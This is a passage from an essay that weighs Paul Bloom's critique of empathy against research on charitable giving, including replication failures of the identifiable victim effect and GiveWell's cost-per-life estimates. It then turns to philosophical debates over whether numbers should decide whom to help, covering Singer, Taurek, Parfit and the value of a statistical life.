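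Bloom also draws on Tania Singer's research with the Buddhist monk Matthieu Ricard, which he takes to show that empathy exhausts people while compassion gives them energy. When Bloom's uncle had cancer, he preferred doctors who were calm, clear and respectful to those who shared his anxiety. A psychiatrist in the audience at the lecture disagreed. He said that empathy had been one of the pillars of his work for fifty years, though he didn't necessarily feel his patients' pain. Bloom wants to keep much of what the psychiatrist was defending, such as listening and putting himself in the patient's situation.

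The theologian Stephen Pope wondered whether anyone believes that feeling what others feel is necessary for being good, let alone sufficient. Probably few people do, if asked in those terms. But Bloom also makes a stronger claim, that people would be better off without emotional empathy as a moral guide. The experiments he relies on are about compassion as much as empathy.

### A child on a waiting list

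Daniel Batson had spent years gathering evidence that empathy leads people to help for another's sake. In *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (1995), he and his colleagues tested whether it could also make them unfair. They played students an interview with a fictional terminally ill child, Sheri Summers, who was on a waiting list for a medicine that could make the rest of her life more comfortable. The students could move her up the list, but they were told that this would put her ahead of children who had waited longer or were in greater need.

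Some students were told to listen objectively, and others to imagine how the child, Sheri, felt. Of those who imagined her feelings, 73 percent moved her up, compared with a minority of the rest. Yet the students who favored Sheri generally agreed with the others that favoring her was less fair. So they still had a sense of justice, but they cared more about her than about being fair.

Bloom tells this story as a case against empathy, but Batson was again using "empathy" to mean compassion. The students rated themselves on feelings such as sympathy and tenderness, and nobody measured whether they shared Sheri's pain. The paper's subtitle is *When Compassion and Justice Conflict*. The best-known experiment against empathy is therefore equally evidence against trusting compassion, which Bloom recommends, unless something else restrains it.

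The experiment was fairly small, and the participants were all American students who had heard from only one child. If they had heard from every child on the list, they might have felt for all of them and left the order alone. But a hospital administrator can't interview everybody and is likely to hear most about children with persistent parents. Ranking children by need and waiting time protects those nobody has pleaded for.

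### One girl or millions of people

Researchers have tested whether people favor a single victim over many mostly by asking for money. The "identifiable victim effect" is the reported tendency to give more to one named person than to a statistical group. The effect is hard to isolate because a name and a photograph also provide information, and donors may be responding to that. In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) avoided this problem by telling people only whether the recipient had already been chosen, not who it was. People were more generous to a recipient who had already been chosen than to one who would be chosen later.

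A later study, *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007), became more famous because it also tested what happens when donors think harder. In its first experiment, participants received five dollars for filling in a survey and could give some of it to a charity. Some saw a picture of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who was at risk of starvation. Others read figures about food shortages affecting millions of people in Africa. Half of each group first had a short lesson explaining that people tend to give more to identified victims than to statistical ones. The average gifts were as follows.

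| | No lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Rokia | $2.83 | $1.36 |
| Millions of people | $1.17 | $1.26 |

People who had the lesson gave Rokia less than half as much as people who hadn't, and they gave barely more to statistical victims. Small's group also tried a version of the lesson that stressed how little people give to statistical victims. With either wording, average gifts ranged only from $1.00 to $1.43 for both kinds of victim, according to The Decision Lab's *How priming affected donation amounts by 96%*. In another experiment, people who had just done some arithmetic gave Rokia less than people who had just answered questions about their feelings, but the arithmetic didn't increase gifts to statistical victims.

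This looked bad for both defenders and critics of empathy. Critics could say that donors cared more about one girl than about millions. But if donors who think analytically just give less, a campaign against empathy could leave charities with less money that is spent no better.

*The "identified victim" effect* (Kogut and Ritov, 2005) compared appeals for one sick child with appeals for a group of eight, with and without the children's pictures. The appeal for a single child with a picture raised considerably more money than the others. The drug the children needed cost the same in total whether it would save one child or all eight, so donors could not justify this preference by arguing that money does more for one child than it does when split among eight.

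### The effect that faded

These findings have not held up well. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one failed attempt to repeat the 2007 study. Maier and colleagues (2023) found that people were no more generous to an identified victim than to statistical ones, and that the lesson made no difference. The two studies are not quite comparable, because Maier's participants made decisions about hypothetical money, while Small's gave away real dollars.

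Pooled results are similar. In 2016 Lee and Feeley combined 41 effects from 22 experiments and found a correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Maier's group later corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and the estimate fell to 0.002. The estimate from the largest single study, with 12,802 participants, was 0.004.

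Other researchers repeated the comparison between one child and eight, asking 1,835 Americans to imagine they had five dollars to donate. Neither the pictures nor the number of children affected what people said they would give. In *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024) found across five studies with 7,996 participants that identifying a victim changed how donors felt but not how much they donated. In *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, the fundraiser Howard Lake (2026) describes a replication review led by René Bekkers at VU Amsterdam. According to the review, the identifiable victim effect also failed to appear in field experiments, where the money is real.

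The effect may still occur in some circumstances, but a name and a photograph alone seem to make little difference to how much people give. Bloom's critics also lose some support, because the claim that analytic thought makes donors callous came from the same experiments and is no better supported than the effect such thought was supposed to remove.

Bloom's claim that people favor their own group has better support. Chan and Feldman (2025), in *Factors impacting effective altruism*, repeated four earlier studies of charitable giving with 1,403 Americans and found a clear preference for helping members of one's own group. The effect was about half a standard deviation, which is substantial in this kind of research. The experiment doesn't show that empathy causes this preference, since people may also believe that they owe more to those closer to them. But if the people in greatest need mostly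 live elsewhere, the preference makes donors less likely to help them, whatever its cause.

### Two thousand birds and two hundred thousand

The study comparing one child with eight supports another of Bloom's charges, that people are insensitive to numbers. The Americans in that study did not favor the single child, but they offered no more to save eight children than to save one.

In the best-known study of this kind, from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much their households would pay for nets to keep migratory waterfowl from drowning in ponds of waste oil. They told one group that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000, and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so people were apparently willing to pay only a tenth more to save a hundred times as many birds.

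Critics found a flaw in the questions, which also described each number as a share of the whole bird population ("much less than 1 percent," "less than 1 percent" and "about 2 percent"). Someone who cared about the survival of the species, and not about each bird, had little reason to give very different answers. The respondents were also recruited in shopping malls and didn't have to pay anything. Exxon, which was facing claims over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, funded the work and stood to gain if such surveys looked unreliable. The study is therefore weak evidence by itself, especially about compassion, because respondents may have been naming a sum that felt right for a good environmental cause.

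A more recent experiment avoids some of these problems. Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath (2025), in *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving*, gave some potential donors figures showing that an intervention was highly effective and gave others figures showing that it barely helped. Both groups donated roughly the same amount on average. The donors seem to have noticed the figures without taking in what they meant.

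People are better at directing help to where it is most needed when they can compare their options. An online game recorded more than 2.7 million choices about giving by 257,000 participants in 203 countries. On average, players valued helping three strangers more than giving to themselves, and helping six strangers more than helping a relative. In a review posted on PREreview, Bekkers doubted that these players were typical, because many had probably come from a website where they had just been solving moral dilemmas. The players also saw their options together on a screen, while few real donors see one child and six strangers side by side.

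A fundraiser can get a similar result by changing the order of the questions. In "unit asking," donors say what they would give to help one person, then what they would give to help the whole group. Moche and colleagues found that this made donors more sensitive to the number of people in need, and according to Lake, it is one of the findings that survive replication. So the insensitivity is not a fixed limit on how much people can care. Donors who see a single appeal have nothing to compare it with, and they may settle on an amount that seems decent.

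### Can reasoning steer a feeling?

Unit asking resembles what Persson and Savulescu recommend to individuals. They think Bloom is right that spontaneous empathy is biased and bad with numbers, but wrong about what to do about it. In their view, empathizing with someone's pain means imagining feeling it, not actually feeling it. People sometimes do this automatically, but they can also do it on purpose and use reasoning to decide whose feelings to imagine.

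Persson and Savulescu, like Nagel, compare caring about others with caring about one's own future. Pain a year away hardly bothers you, but if you picture it in detail, you may become more willing to do something about it now. Similarly, someone repelled by a dirty or disfigured stranger can reflect that these features don't make the stranger's suffering matter less, and then try to imagine it. For a large group, they suggest imagining the suffering of one arbitrarily chosen member and then telling yourself that everyone else's is just as real. They don't expect this to make anyone perfectly impartial.

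They fear that without empathy people would care about nobody, perhaps not even their future selves. They also deny that compassion is a safer guide, because people feel more compassion for friends than for strangers, and more for one identifiable person than for an anonymous crowd. They think this is because empathy motivates compassion.

Persson and Savulescu are right that compassion is biased, as Batson's experiment shows. It is less clear that compassion depends on empathy. Tania Singer and her colleagues found that the two involve different brain networks, and Bloom says that children aged one to three show plenty of kindness and concern, while empathy develops later and less reliably. A passerby can also pull someone out of the path of a bus with no time to imagine anything. Persson and Savulescu answer that such a person may have a habit of helping that empathy created earlier in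 life. That is possible but would be very hard to test. Compassion could be selective for the simpler reason that people have to notice someone before they can feel anything for them.

Other defenders of empathy argue that it is a virtue, something like courage. A courageous person has learned to respond to danger in the right way, not to minimize fear, and people can similarly learn to empathize with the right people to the right degree. On this view, a person who feels only for their own group has too little empathy for everyone else, not too much for insiders. Prinz thinks this is hopeless, because he considers empathy intrinsically biased. But some evidence suggests that training can change it. When researchers taught volunteers to resonate with the suffering they saw in videos, the volunteers reported more empathy and more negative feelings. After a course in compassion, the same kind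 of video left them with more positive feelings. In another study, children who read Harry Potter novels showed better attitudes toward stigmatized groups.

These results count against the idea that empathy is fixed, but most of them concern how strongly people feel, not whom they feel for. A defense of empathy as a guide would need evidence that training makes people lastingly fairer when they have to choose whom to help. Bloom doubts that individuals can correct such biases by trying hard. He compares empathy to racial bias, which he thinks societies have reduced more by making it shameful to act on than by telling people to resist it. The waiting list in Batson's study is a similar social device, because the people who draw it up can care about sick children without having to make a new effort to be fair each time they meet one.

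### People who give a great deal

If empathy got in the way of impartial help, people who do a great deal to help strangers should have less of it. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared 119 effective altruists, 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger, and 176 ordinary adults. The effective altruists reported giving away about 16 percent of their income, the organ donors 10 percent and the ordinary adults 4 percent.

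The effective altruists were generally better at reasoning, and the organ donors were more empathic. Both groups approved more than ordinary adults did of people who help distant strangers rather than do less good for someone close. When participants chose between a smaller sum for themselves and a larger one for another person, who might be a close friend or a stranger, the organ donors were more generous than the effective altruists. Across the study, empathy and reasoning each predicted more impartial and effective giving, and people with a lot of both often did best.

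These are correlations, so they can't show that empathy made anyone impartial. People who donate a kidney to a stranger are also very unusual, and their empathy may reach further than most people's. But the results are hard to reconcile with Bloom's claim that people would be better off without emotional empathy as a moral guide, because in at least some people such empathy goes along with the kind of help he wants to see.

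Reasoning about effectiveness seems to influence donors in general less than people think. In a 2026 meta-analysis, Hornsey, Spence and Chapman combined results from 124 papers with 74,797 participants. People who felt more empathy gave more, with a correlation of 0.25. Giving was more strongly correlated, at 0.42, with how effective donors said they thought a charity was. But when researchers varied the information donors received about effectiveness, the correlation was only 0.03, which is close to zero. Donors may decide that a charity is effective because they already like it. Few donors, then, now follow Bloom's advice to let reasoning direct compassion, though the studies don't show that they couldn't learn to.

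### "Suicidal empathy"

Since 2025, a cruder attack on empathy has become part of American politics. Gad Saad, a marketing professor at Concordia University who writes about evolution and behavior, uses the phrase "suicidal empathy" for empathy that is too strong or has the wrong targets. He argues, including in his 2026 book *Suicidal Empathy*, that Western societies are harming themselves by being too kind to groups such as illegal immigrants and criminals. Elon Musk made the idea famous in early 2025, when he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that empathy was "the fundamental weakness of Western civilization." Musk added that he believed in caring about other people, but that one should also have empathy for civilization. Critics replied that such arguments give people an excuse to ignore suffering.

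Saad and Bloom agree that people who feel for someone in front of them can overlook the burden that helping places on others. But Bloom's evidence suggests that people feel too little for outsiders, whereas Saad thinks that Westerners feel too much for them. Bloom wants people to use reasoning to correct their bias toward their own group, while Saad wants them to put their own society first. Saad would need a separate argument to show that the interests of foreigners count for less.

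Bloom's lecture uses anti-immigrant rhetoric as an example of how politicians exploit empathy. He mentions the commentator Ann Coulter, whose book *Adios, America* tells story after story of rapes by immigrants. Readers feel terrible for the victims and become angry at immigrants in general. Bloom would presumably object in the same way if a single photograph of a drowned refugee settled a country's asylum policy. In both cases he would want to know how many people, including those who want to come, the policy would help or harm, and how much. Saad could be right that a particular policy does more harm than good, but he would have to show it by weighing those effects rather than assume it by calling the policy suicidal.

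## Should the numbers decide whom to help?

Bloom wants donors and governments to ask how many people their help would reach. He assumes that helping more people is better than helping fewer, which some philosophers deny. The best-known argument for helping distant strangers starts with a case that doesn't require comparing numbers of people.

### The child in the pond

In November 1971, about nine million refugees from East Bengal needed food, shelter and medical care. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and the rest of the world had given about £65 million. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that people in rich countries were acting wrongly by not giving more. He imagined walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. He ought to wade in and pull the child out, he argued, because muddy clothes are insignificant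 next to a child's death.

Few people disagree about the pond, and Singer used that agreement to reach a conclusion about strangers in Bengal. A *Study Guide* from an online textbook on utilitarianism divides his argument into four premises, which come to roughly this:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are very bad.
2. People in rich countries can prevent some of this by giving money.
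3. They can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant, for example by not buying clothes they don't need.
4. Anyone who can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant ought to do it.

It follows that people in rich countries ought to give. Singer considers this a duty rather than generosity, so he thinks those who don't give are doing wrong. He quoted Thomas Aquinas, who held that the rich owe their surplus to the poor.

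The pond supports the fourth premise, which makes no exception for victims who are far away or for cases where other people could also help. Singer thought neither exception was justified. Being near someone may make us more likely to help, but this doesn't show that we ought to help them first. People once knew better what their neighbors needed, but aid workers can now direct a donation in Bengal almost as well as we could help someone nearby. A person at the pond would hardly be less obliged to act because several others were standing around doing nothing. Someone might object that nobody has to give more than £5, because there would be enough if everybody gave that much. Singer answered that this would follow only if everybody did give £5, and not everybody does.

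The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject a premise. The fourth is the most open to doubt, because narrower principles explain the pond case equally well. The *Study Guide* lists objections based on salience, emergencies and repeatability. A child drowning in front of you is hard to ignore, so walking past may show a callousness that failing to donate does not. Perhaps people must help in rare emergencies but not with problems that never end. Repeatability seems the most serious objection. A rescue at a pond is over in minutes, while a donor who has saved one child can save another tomorrow, and many small sacrifices eventually add up to a significant one. But this only limits how much people must give, so it doesn't excuse someone who has given nothing.

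Singer preferred a stronger principle, that we ought to prevent something bad unless doing so would sacrifice something of *comparable* importance. That could require people to keep giving until another gift would cause them and their dependents as much suffering as it relieved. According to The Tablet's *Should you save a child in danger?* (2026), he is still asked about the pond so often that he compares it to fans demanding "Satisfaction" at every Rolling Stones concert.

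In Singer's pond example, a passerby must choose between saving a drowning child and sparing a pair of trousers. If distance doesn't matter, a donor could help any of millions of people, but not all of them. Singer argues that the donor should give, but the donor needs some other basis for choosing who gets the money.

### Four hundred lives or five hundred

An obvious answer is to save as many people as possible. In the essay *Feeling Moral*, Eliezer Yudkowsky applies this to a choice with an uncertain outcome. You can either save 400 lives for certain or take a 90 percent chance of saving 500 and a 10 percent chance of saving none. The expected number saved is the sum of each possible number multiplied by its probability. For the gamble, that is 0.9 × 500 + 0.1 × 0 = 450, which is more than 400.

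Yudkowsky says most people still choose saving 400 lives for certain. When they hear the same options described in terms of deaths, most choose the gamble.

| | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| In lives saved | 400 saved | 90% chance that 500 are saved, 10% that nobody is |
| In deaths | 100 die | 90% chance that nobody dies, 10% that 500 do |
| Expected number saved | 400 | 450 |

Anyone who switches is responding to the wording, since the same people live or die either way. This is a good reason to distrust the feeling that one option is obviously right. But it doesn't show which option is better, because the feelings produced by the two wordings are equally suspect.

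Yudkowsky defends the gamble by arguing that the five-hundredth life is worth as much as the first, so extra lives shouldn't get less weight. He tells readers who find this cold to "shut up and multiply." If the same choice came up a hundred times, the certain option would save 40,000 people and the gamble about 45,000. This comparison gives little support for the gamble if the choice comes up only once.

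A better argument is based on each person's chance of living. Suppose none of the 500 people in danger knows who would be among the 400 saved by the certain option. That option gives each of them an 80 percent chance of living, and the gamble gives each of them 90 percent. All 500 would want you to gamble, and we can see why without adding one person's life to another's. The argument no longer works if everybody knows which 100 people the certain option would leave to die, because the other 400 would then be risking their lives for those 100 if you gambled. It also leaves out anything that might make one big disaster worse than many separate deaths, such as the loss of a whole town.

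### What it costs to save a life

Donors usually have to compare costs as well as probabilities. GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, recommends four. *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, gives these average costs per life saved for the money GiveWell directed in 2022–2024.

| Charity | Program | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Helen Keller Intl | Vitamin A supplements | $3,500 |
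| Malaria Consortium | Preventive malaria medicine | $4,000 |
| New Incentives | Cash for vaccinating infants | $4,500 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | Mosquito nets | $5,500 |

On these figures, $100,000 would save about 29 lives through Helen Keller Intl and about 18 through the Against Malaria Foundation. If both estimates were exact, a donor who only wanted to save lives would give to Helen Keller Intl.

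The numbers are far from exact, as one of GiveWell's own calculations shows. GiveWell (2026) explains a $9.6 million grant to distribute nets in Ituri, a province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, roughly as follows.

1. At $24 for each child under five, the money reaches 400,000 children.
2. About 24 percent of them would have slept under a net anyway, which leaves some 300,000.
3. The nets protect them for about a year and a half.
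4. Without nets, about 1.1 percent of these children would die of malaria each year.
5. Nets prevent about half of those deaths.

Multiplying 300,000 by 1.5, 0.011 and 0.5 gives about 2,500 deaths prevented, at roughly $3,800 each. After including older people and making several adjustments, GiveWell estimates a cost of $3,700 per life saved.

The death rate in step 4 is the least certain number. GiveWell gives only even odds that the true rate is between 0.44 and 1.8 percent. With everything else unchanged, the lower rate would raise the cost per life to more than $9,000, and the higher rate would reduce it to about $2,300. An error of this kind could easily explain the difference between $3,500 and $5,500 in the table.

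Donors also have a reason to be suspicious of whichever charity comes out cheapest. If a donor compares many rough estimates and picks the best, the winner will often be a charity whose estimate happened to be too favorable, which statisticians call the optimizer's curse. GiveWell says in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* that it guards against this by marking down results that look too good. For example, it counts only 13 percent of the gain in adult income that one trial found from treating children for worms. Helen Keller Intl has the lowest cost in the table, but it isn't clear that a donor should prefer it, because it is also the only one of the four charities whose evidence GiveWell rates "very strong" and not "exceptionally strong."

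GiveWell (2017) calls its estimates "extremely rough" and says it doesn't take them literally. It also weighs a charity's track record and the strength of the evidence. In 2011 it found that errors in another organization's published estimate had made the figure wrong by a factor of about 100. Charities' advertising can be even less accurate, as when it implies that a $10 net saves a life, since most children who receive one would have survived without it.

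Rough estimates are still useful when the differences are large. Yudkowsky compares raising $700,000 for one bone marrow transplant with spending the same amount on mosquito nets. At GiveWell's estimate of $5,500 per life saved, the nets would save about 127 people. Even if that estimate were ten times too low, they would save about a dozen.

Funders now use calculations of this kind to direct large sums. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving (2026), a large funder, announced a joint grant with GiveWell of $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* estimates that the grant will prevent about 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100, though nobody will ever be able to say which children it saved. To check that nets work in the country, GiveWell's researchers compared children born in the year after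 a net campaign with children born just before one. According to GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”*, mortality was 16 percent lower among those born after, but the margin of error includes no difference. The result was clearer when the researchers combined all the groups born after a campaign, and trials in other countries provide further evidence.

### Taurek's coin

All these calculations assume that saving more people is better. John Taurek denied this in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). In his main example, six people will die without a drug. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, and the other five need a fifth each. Most people think you should save the five unless there is a special reason not to.

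Taurek first supposed that David is a friend of yours. He thought you could give David the drug without doing wrong, and he suspected that many people would agree. But if you had a duty to save the five, liking David better would be a feeble excuse. An army doctor who had orders to treat five soldiers couldn't justify giving their medicine to a friend. Taurek concluded that you have no duty to save the five.

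He then supposed that the drug belongs to David. You might tell David that his death would be very bad, but five deaths would be worse. David could reply, "Worse for whom?" His death is worse for him, and each of the five could say the same about theirs, but nobody loses five lives. Taurek thought David could keep the drug without wronging anyone, so he saw no reason why you couldn't give David your own drug if his life matters more to you than the lives of the five.

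If you have no special concern for any of the six, Taurek would have you flip a coin. Each person then has an even chance of living, which he thought expressed equal concern for all of them. He said he would do the same with fifty people on one side and one on the other.

### Parfit's reply

Derek Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, answered that David may keep the drug because the life at stake is his own. This permission is agent-relative, so it doesn't extend to other people. Most of us think you may save your own arm instead of a stranger's life. If that permission didn't depend on whose arm it was, a bystander who could easily save either one stranger's arm or another stranger's life would be free to save the arm. Taurek accepted this conclusion, but Parfit could think of nobody else who did.

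Parfit's answer about the friend is similar. Losing someone you love is terrible, and perhaps morality doesn't require you to accept that loss to save five strangers. It doesn't follow that someone who would lose nothing may also let the five die. Parfit thought that if David were only an acquaintance, most people would sooner give up the claim that you may save him than the claim that you should save the five.

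It is harder to say for whom five deaths are worse than one. Taurek argued that if five deaths were a worse outcome, David, who can save either himself or five others, would be morally deficient for preferring their deaths to his own, and he clearly isn't. Parfit replied that people can blamelessly prefer the worse outcome when the better one would require too great a sacrifice of them.

Taurek also claimed not to understand what it means to add up the suffering of different people, since many people's minor headaches don't amount to anybody's migraine. C. S. Lewis had similarly argued that if two people in a room each have a toothache, nobody is in twice the pain. Parfit pointed out that a person who has fifty headaches over a lifetime has suffered more than a person who has one, although the fifty headaches never occur all at once. If pains can add up without being felt at the same time,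 it isn't obvious why the same person must feel them all.

These replies show that Taurek didn't prove his view, but they don't quite prove that you should save the five. Parfit's own reason for saving the five was that we give equal weight to saving each person, so saving more people has more weight. Taurek could object that flipping a coin also gives everyone equal weight.

### What about the extra person?

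Another attempt to break this deadlock adds people one at a time. Pomona College's notes on Taurek give an example with three people. If you can save either Able or Charlie but not both, it is fair to flip a coin. Now suppose Baker is also in danger, and you can save him along with Able. If you still flip a coin, you are doing exactly what you would have done without Baker, and he can complain that you have treated his life as if it counted for nothing. If his life counts for as much as Charlie's, it should break the tie.

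*Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) allows that Taurek may be right that no one person's loss grows when more people suffer the same thing. But it asks why the additional people's losses should count for nothing. This argument doesn't require adding up happiness or supposing that anyone suffers a loss five times over.

Taurek could answer that Baker does count, because he has the same even chance as the other two. He does have that chance, but only because he happens to be on the same side as Able. His own need had no effect on what you did, since you would have tossed the same coin without him.

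A lottery could take account of both fairness and numbers. In the original example, all six people could put their names in a hat. If you draw David's name, he gets the drug, and if you draw any other name, the other five all get it. David then has one chance in six and the five have five chances in six. On average this saves about 4.3 people, compared with 3 for a coin toss and 5 for always saving the larger group. Lawlor, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, also denies that we must choose between caring about numbers and caring about each person's chances.

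The trouble with drawing names from a hat is that one time in six, David's name would be drawn and the other five would die. If the six had to agree on a rule before they knew which of them would need the whole supply, always saving the larger group would give each of them a five in six chance of living. Drawing names would give each about a 72 percent chance, and flipping a coin 50 percent. All of them would therefore have reason to choose the first rule. The real David never had a chance to agree to it, so this doesn't refute Taurek, but it makes it harder to say that saving the five shows David too little respect.

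### Does counting lead to utilitarianism?

Cohen notes in *Don't Count on Taurek* that many philosophers who reject consequentialism still think you should save the greater number. In the drug case, everybody stands to lose the same thing, nobody has a special claim, and you don't have to harm anyone. A person can consistently go by the numbers in such cases and still save a friend before several strangers, or refuse to twist a child's arm to get an injured stranger to the hospital.

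They can also deny that enough small harms outweigh a large one. Parfit suggested that people who would prevent one great harm before any number of much smaller ones may really want to give priority to whoever is worst off. He tested this with a choice between saving one person with arthritis from going blind and saving many blind people from getting arthritis. Blindness is the greater harm, but anyone left unhelped would end up with both conditions, so the one person wouldn't be worse off than the others. If you would help the blind people, you accept that smaller harms can sometimes add up to outweigh a larger one.

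Yudkowsky goes much further. He thinks that enough hiccups would be worse than one person being torn apart by sharks, provided a hiccup is bad at all. In *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”*, he argues that three lives count three times as much as one, however many other people exist, and that two separate harms are exactly twice as bad as one. But he doesn't accept everything people call utilitarianism, and he rejects the claim that virtuous acts always maximize some measure of expected value.

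*The train to crazy town*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses an argument by the economist Tyler Cowen to explain why it may be hard to stop partway. Suppose option A is better than option B in every respect except possibly total well-being. It might involve fewer broken promises and violated rights, for example. If we keep adding well-being to B, either B eventually becomes the better option, so that well-being can outweigh everything else, or each addition matters less and less until further additions hardly matter. Effective altruists dislike the first result, but the second conflicts with their belief that scale matters.

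The essay also describes a button devised by the philosopher Thomas Hurka. Pressing it has a 51 percent chance of doubling all the well-being in existence and a 49 percent chance of destroying everything. Each press raises the expected total by 2 percent, so anyone following the rule that favored gambling on 500 lives would keep pressing. After ten presses the expected total is up by 22 percent, but the chance that anything still exists is about 1 in 840.

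The essay avoids this by denying that every pair of options can be ranked. Different values may not fit on a common scale, so people sometimes have to use judgment. Borrowing a point from Bernard Williams, it says there can be good reason to draw a line somewhere even if there is no particular place where it must go. The drawback is that people who draw lines by judgment may draw them wherever it suits them. But Cowen's argument applies only to theories that rank everything, and someone who saves five people instead of one has compared deaths only with other deaths, not with hiccups. The pressure to rank different kinds of benefit is greater for organizations such as GiveWell, which has to weigh deaths against higher incomes to compare its programs.

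### One child or the meeting

In Kraut's example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, stopping to save a drowning child means missing a meeting that would prevent many more drownings. This case is hard even for someone who weighs deaths only against other deaths.

Singer's stronger principle, which he illustrates with a child drowning in a pond, requires a rescue only if it sacrifices nothing of comparable importance, and here saving the child would mean losing many lives. He also wrote that we ought to prevent as much suffering as we can. So a principle that most people accept because of the drowning child example can imply that you should walk past a drowning child. The argument about the extra person supports the same conclusion, since each of the people who will otherwise drown has as much at stake as the child. Kraut himself leans toward going to the meeting, though more cautiously.

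If the facts are as Kraut describes them, this seems right, however terrible it would be to do. But nobody at the water's edge would know those facts. Suppose you think missing the meeting might lead to 20 deaths. If you go by the expected number of deaths, you should walk on once you think this is more than 5 percent likely. People easily overestimate the importance of their own meetings, and the group could probably wait half an hour or hear from you by phone. The child needs help immediately, and you can see that your help will work. As Hare argued about simple moral principles in general, someone who always stops for a drowning child will probably do more good than someone who works it out each time. The case for following a simple rule is weaker for a donor comparing charities at a desk, who has time to check the figures and no child in front of them.

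### What moves people who calculate?

In a reply to Bloom in Boston Review, Singer described effective altruists as people moved by numbers. One example is Rachel Maley, a pianist in Chicago, who wrote, "Numbers turned me into an altruist." She had learned that the money she spent on an expensive gym membership could cure blindness, and wondered why she hadn't been giving it all along. Another is Matt Wage, who turned down a place at Oxford to work on Wall Street and within a year had earned enough to give away $100,000. Singer said his impression, and he admitted it was only an impression, was that effective altruists can see what life is like for others but rarely mention being emotionally moved. This roughly fits the later survey in which effective altruists stood out for reasoning and organ donors for empathy.

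Numbers alone probably didn't motivate Maley's giving. The price of an eye operation is no reason to cancel a gym membership unless you already care whether people can see. By her own account, Maley used to let sentiment decide which charities she supported, so she was giving before she knew the figures. Hume would say the figures showed her how to get something she already wanted. Singer could reply that she came to see a reason that had been there all along, and her story is compatible with either view.

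Nate Soares, who counts himself an effective altruist, bases altruism on caring. He rejects the idea that people should help out of obligation, since he thinks guilt and shame are poor motivators. He also dislikes talk of an "exciting opportunity" to save lives cheaply. If a stranger told you that a mad scientist had rigged a bomb to destroy Tokyo, and that you could disarm it for $500, it would be grotesque to call this wonderful news. Soares takes the low price of saving a life as a sign that something has gone badly wrong. He tells readers to drop their obligations and do what they want, and if they then find that they care about other people, to join those trying to help.

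One reader objected that Soares had confused whether guilt is a good motive with whether people have obligations, since they could have obligations even if guilt may be a bad motive. The same reader pointed out that "do what you want" would also suit a sadist. This is a fair criticism if Soares is read as answering the amoralist, but he seems to be writing for people who already care and are tired of feeling guilty. Another reader defended the excitement. Most people, this reader argued, already know about the bomb, in the sense that they know the world is full of suffering, but they ignore it because they think they can do nothing. This reader was excited to learn that something could be done.

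## Is it coarse to put numbers on human lives?

Soares thought it grotesque to be thrilled that a life costs so little to save. Some people object even to working out the cost, and call it coarse to put numbers on human lives. They may mean that a number insults people's dignity, or that lives and money don't belong on one scale. They may fear that anyone who counts people stops seeing them as individuals. Or they may distrust someone who starts calculating when a child is dying. A good answer to one of these complaints may not answer the others.

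### Dignity and price

Kant wrote in the *Groundwork* that in an ideal moral community everything would have either a price or a dignity. If a thing has a price, something else of equal value can take its place, as one bicycle can replace another. He thought human beings have dignity, and so no equivalent, because they can govern themselves by a moral law.

Kant defined dignity as "an unconditioned, incomparable value." Schopenhauer considered this an impressive but empty phrase. He argued that an incomparable value is a contradiction, like "the highest number," because a thing has value only for somebody and in comparison with something else. He said the Stoics already understood this when they explained value by how much barley, plus a mule, a person should get for wheat.

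This retort works against people who think of dignity as an enormous quantity. If every life had infinite value, the slightest risk to life would outweigh any other benefit, and nobody could justify driving to a concert. Five lives would also be worth no more than one, since five times infinity is still infinity. But Kant doesn't have to think of dignity as a quantity. When people say that a judge's verdict has no price, they mean that it is not for sale, however much someone offers. Dignity in this sense is a status that rules out certain ways of treating people, such as selling them or killing one patient to give his organs to five others.

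Schopenhauer admired Kant's warning against treating people merely as means because he thought it described egoism so well. In his example, a man fleeing his enemies asks a pedlar about a side road, and the pedlar, seeing only a customer, asks whether he needs any of his wares. Someone who works out how many mosquito nets a donation will buy is not using the children who sleep under them. The few thousand dollars it costs to save a life this way pay for the nets and their delivery. They don't measure the worth of a child, just as a surgeon's bill doesn't measure the worth of the patient, and the children would not be worth less if nets became cheaper.

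So respect for dignity forbids some calculations but not this one. It also gives little guidance when there isn't enough help for everyone, because everyone who needs help has the same dignity.

### The value of a statistical life

Charities estimate what it costs to prevent a death. Governments also decide how much they are willing to spend to prevent one, and many use a figure that economists call the value of a statistical life. The arithmetic behind this figure is simple, although its name is easy to misunderstand.

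1. Each of 10,000 people faces a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying from something in their water, and each would pay $1,000 to remove the risk.
2. Together they would pay 10,000 × $1,000 = $10 million.
3. If nobody treats the water, the expected number of deaths is 10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1.
4. The group would therefore pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

Nobody can say whose death this would be. If the risks are independent, there is a 37 percent chance that none of the 10,000 would have died.

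The $10 million is a price for many small reductions in risk. It doesn't mean that any of these people would accept $10 million to be killed, and a person facing certain death would usually give everything they had to escape it. The figure also leaves out what someone's death would mean to their family, and paying that amount wouldn't make it acceptable to kill someone.

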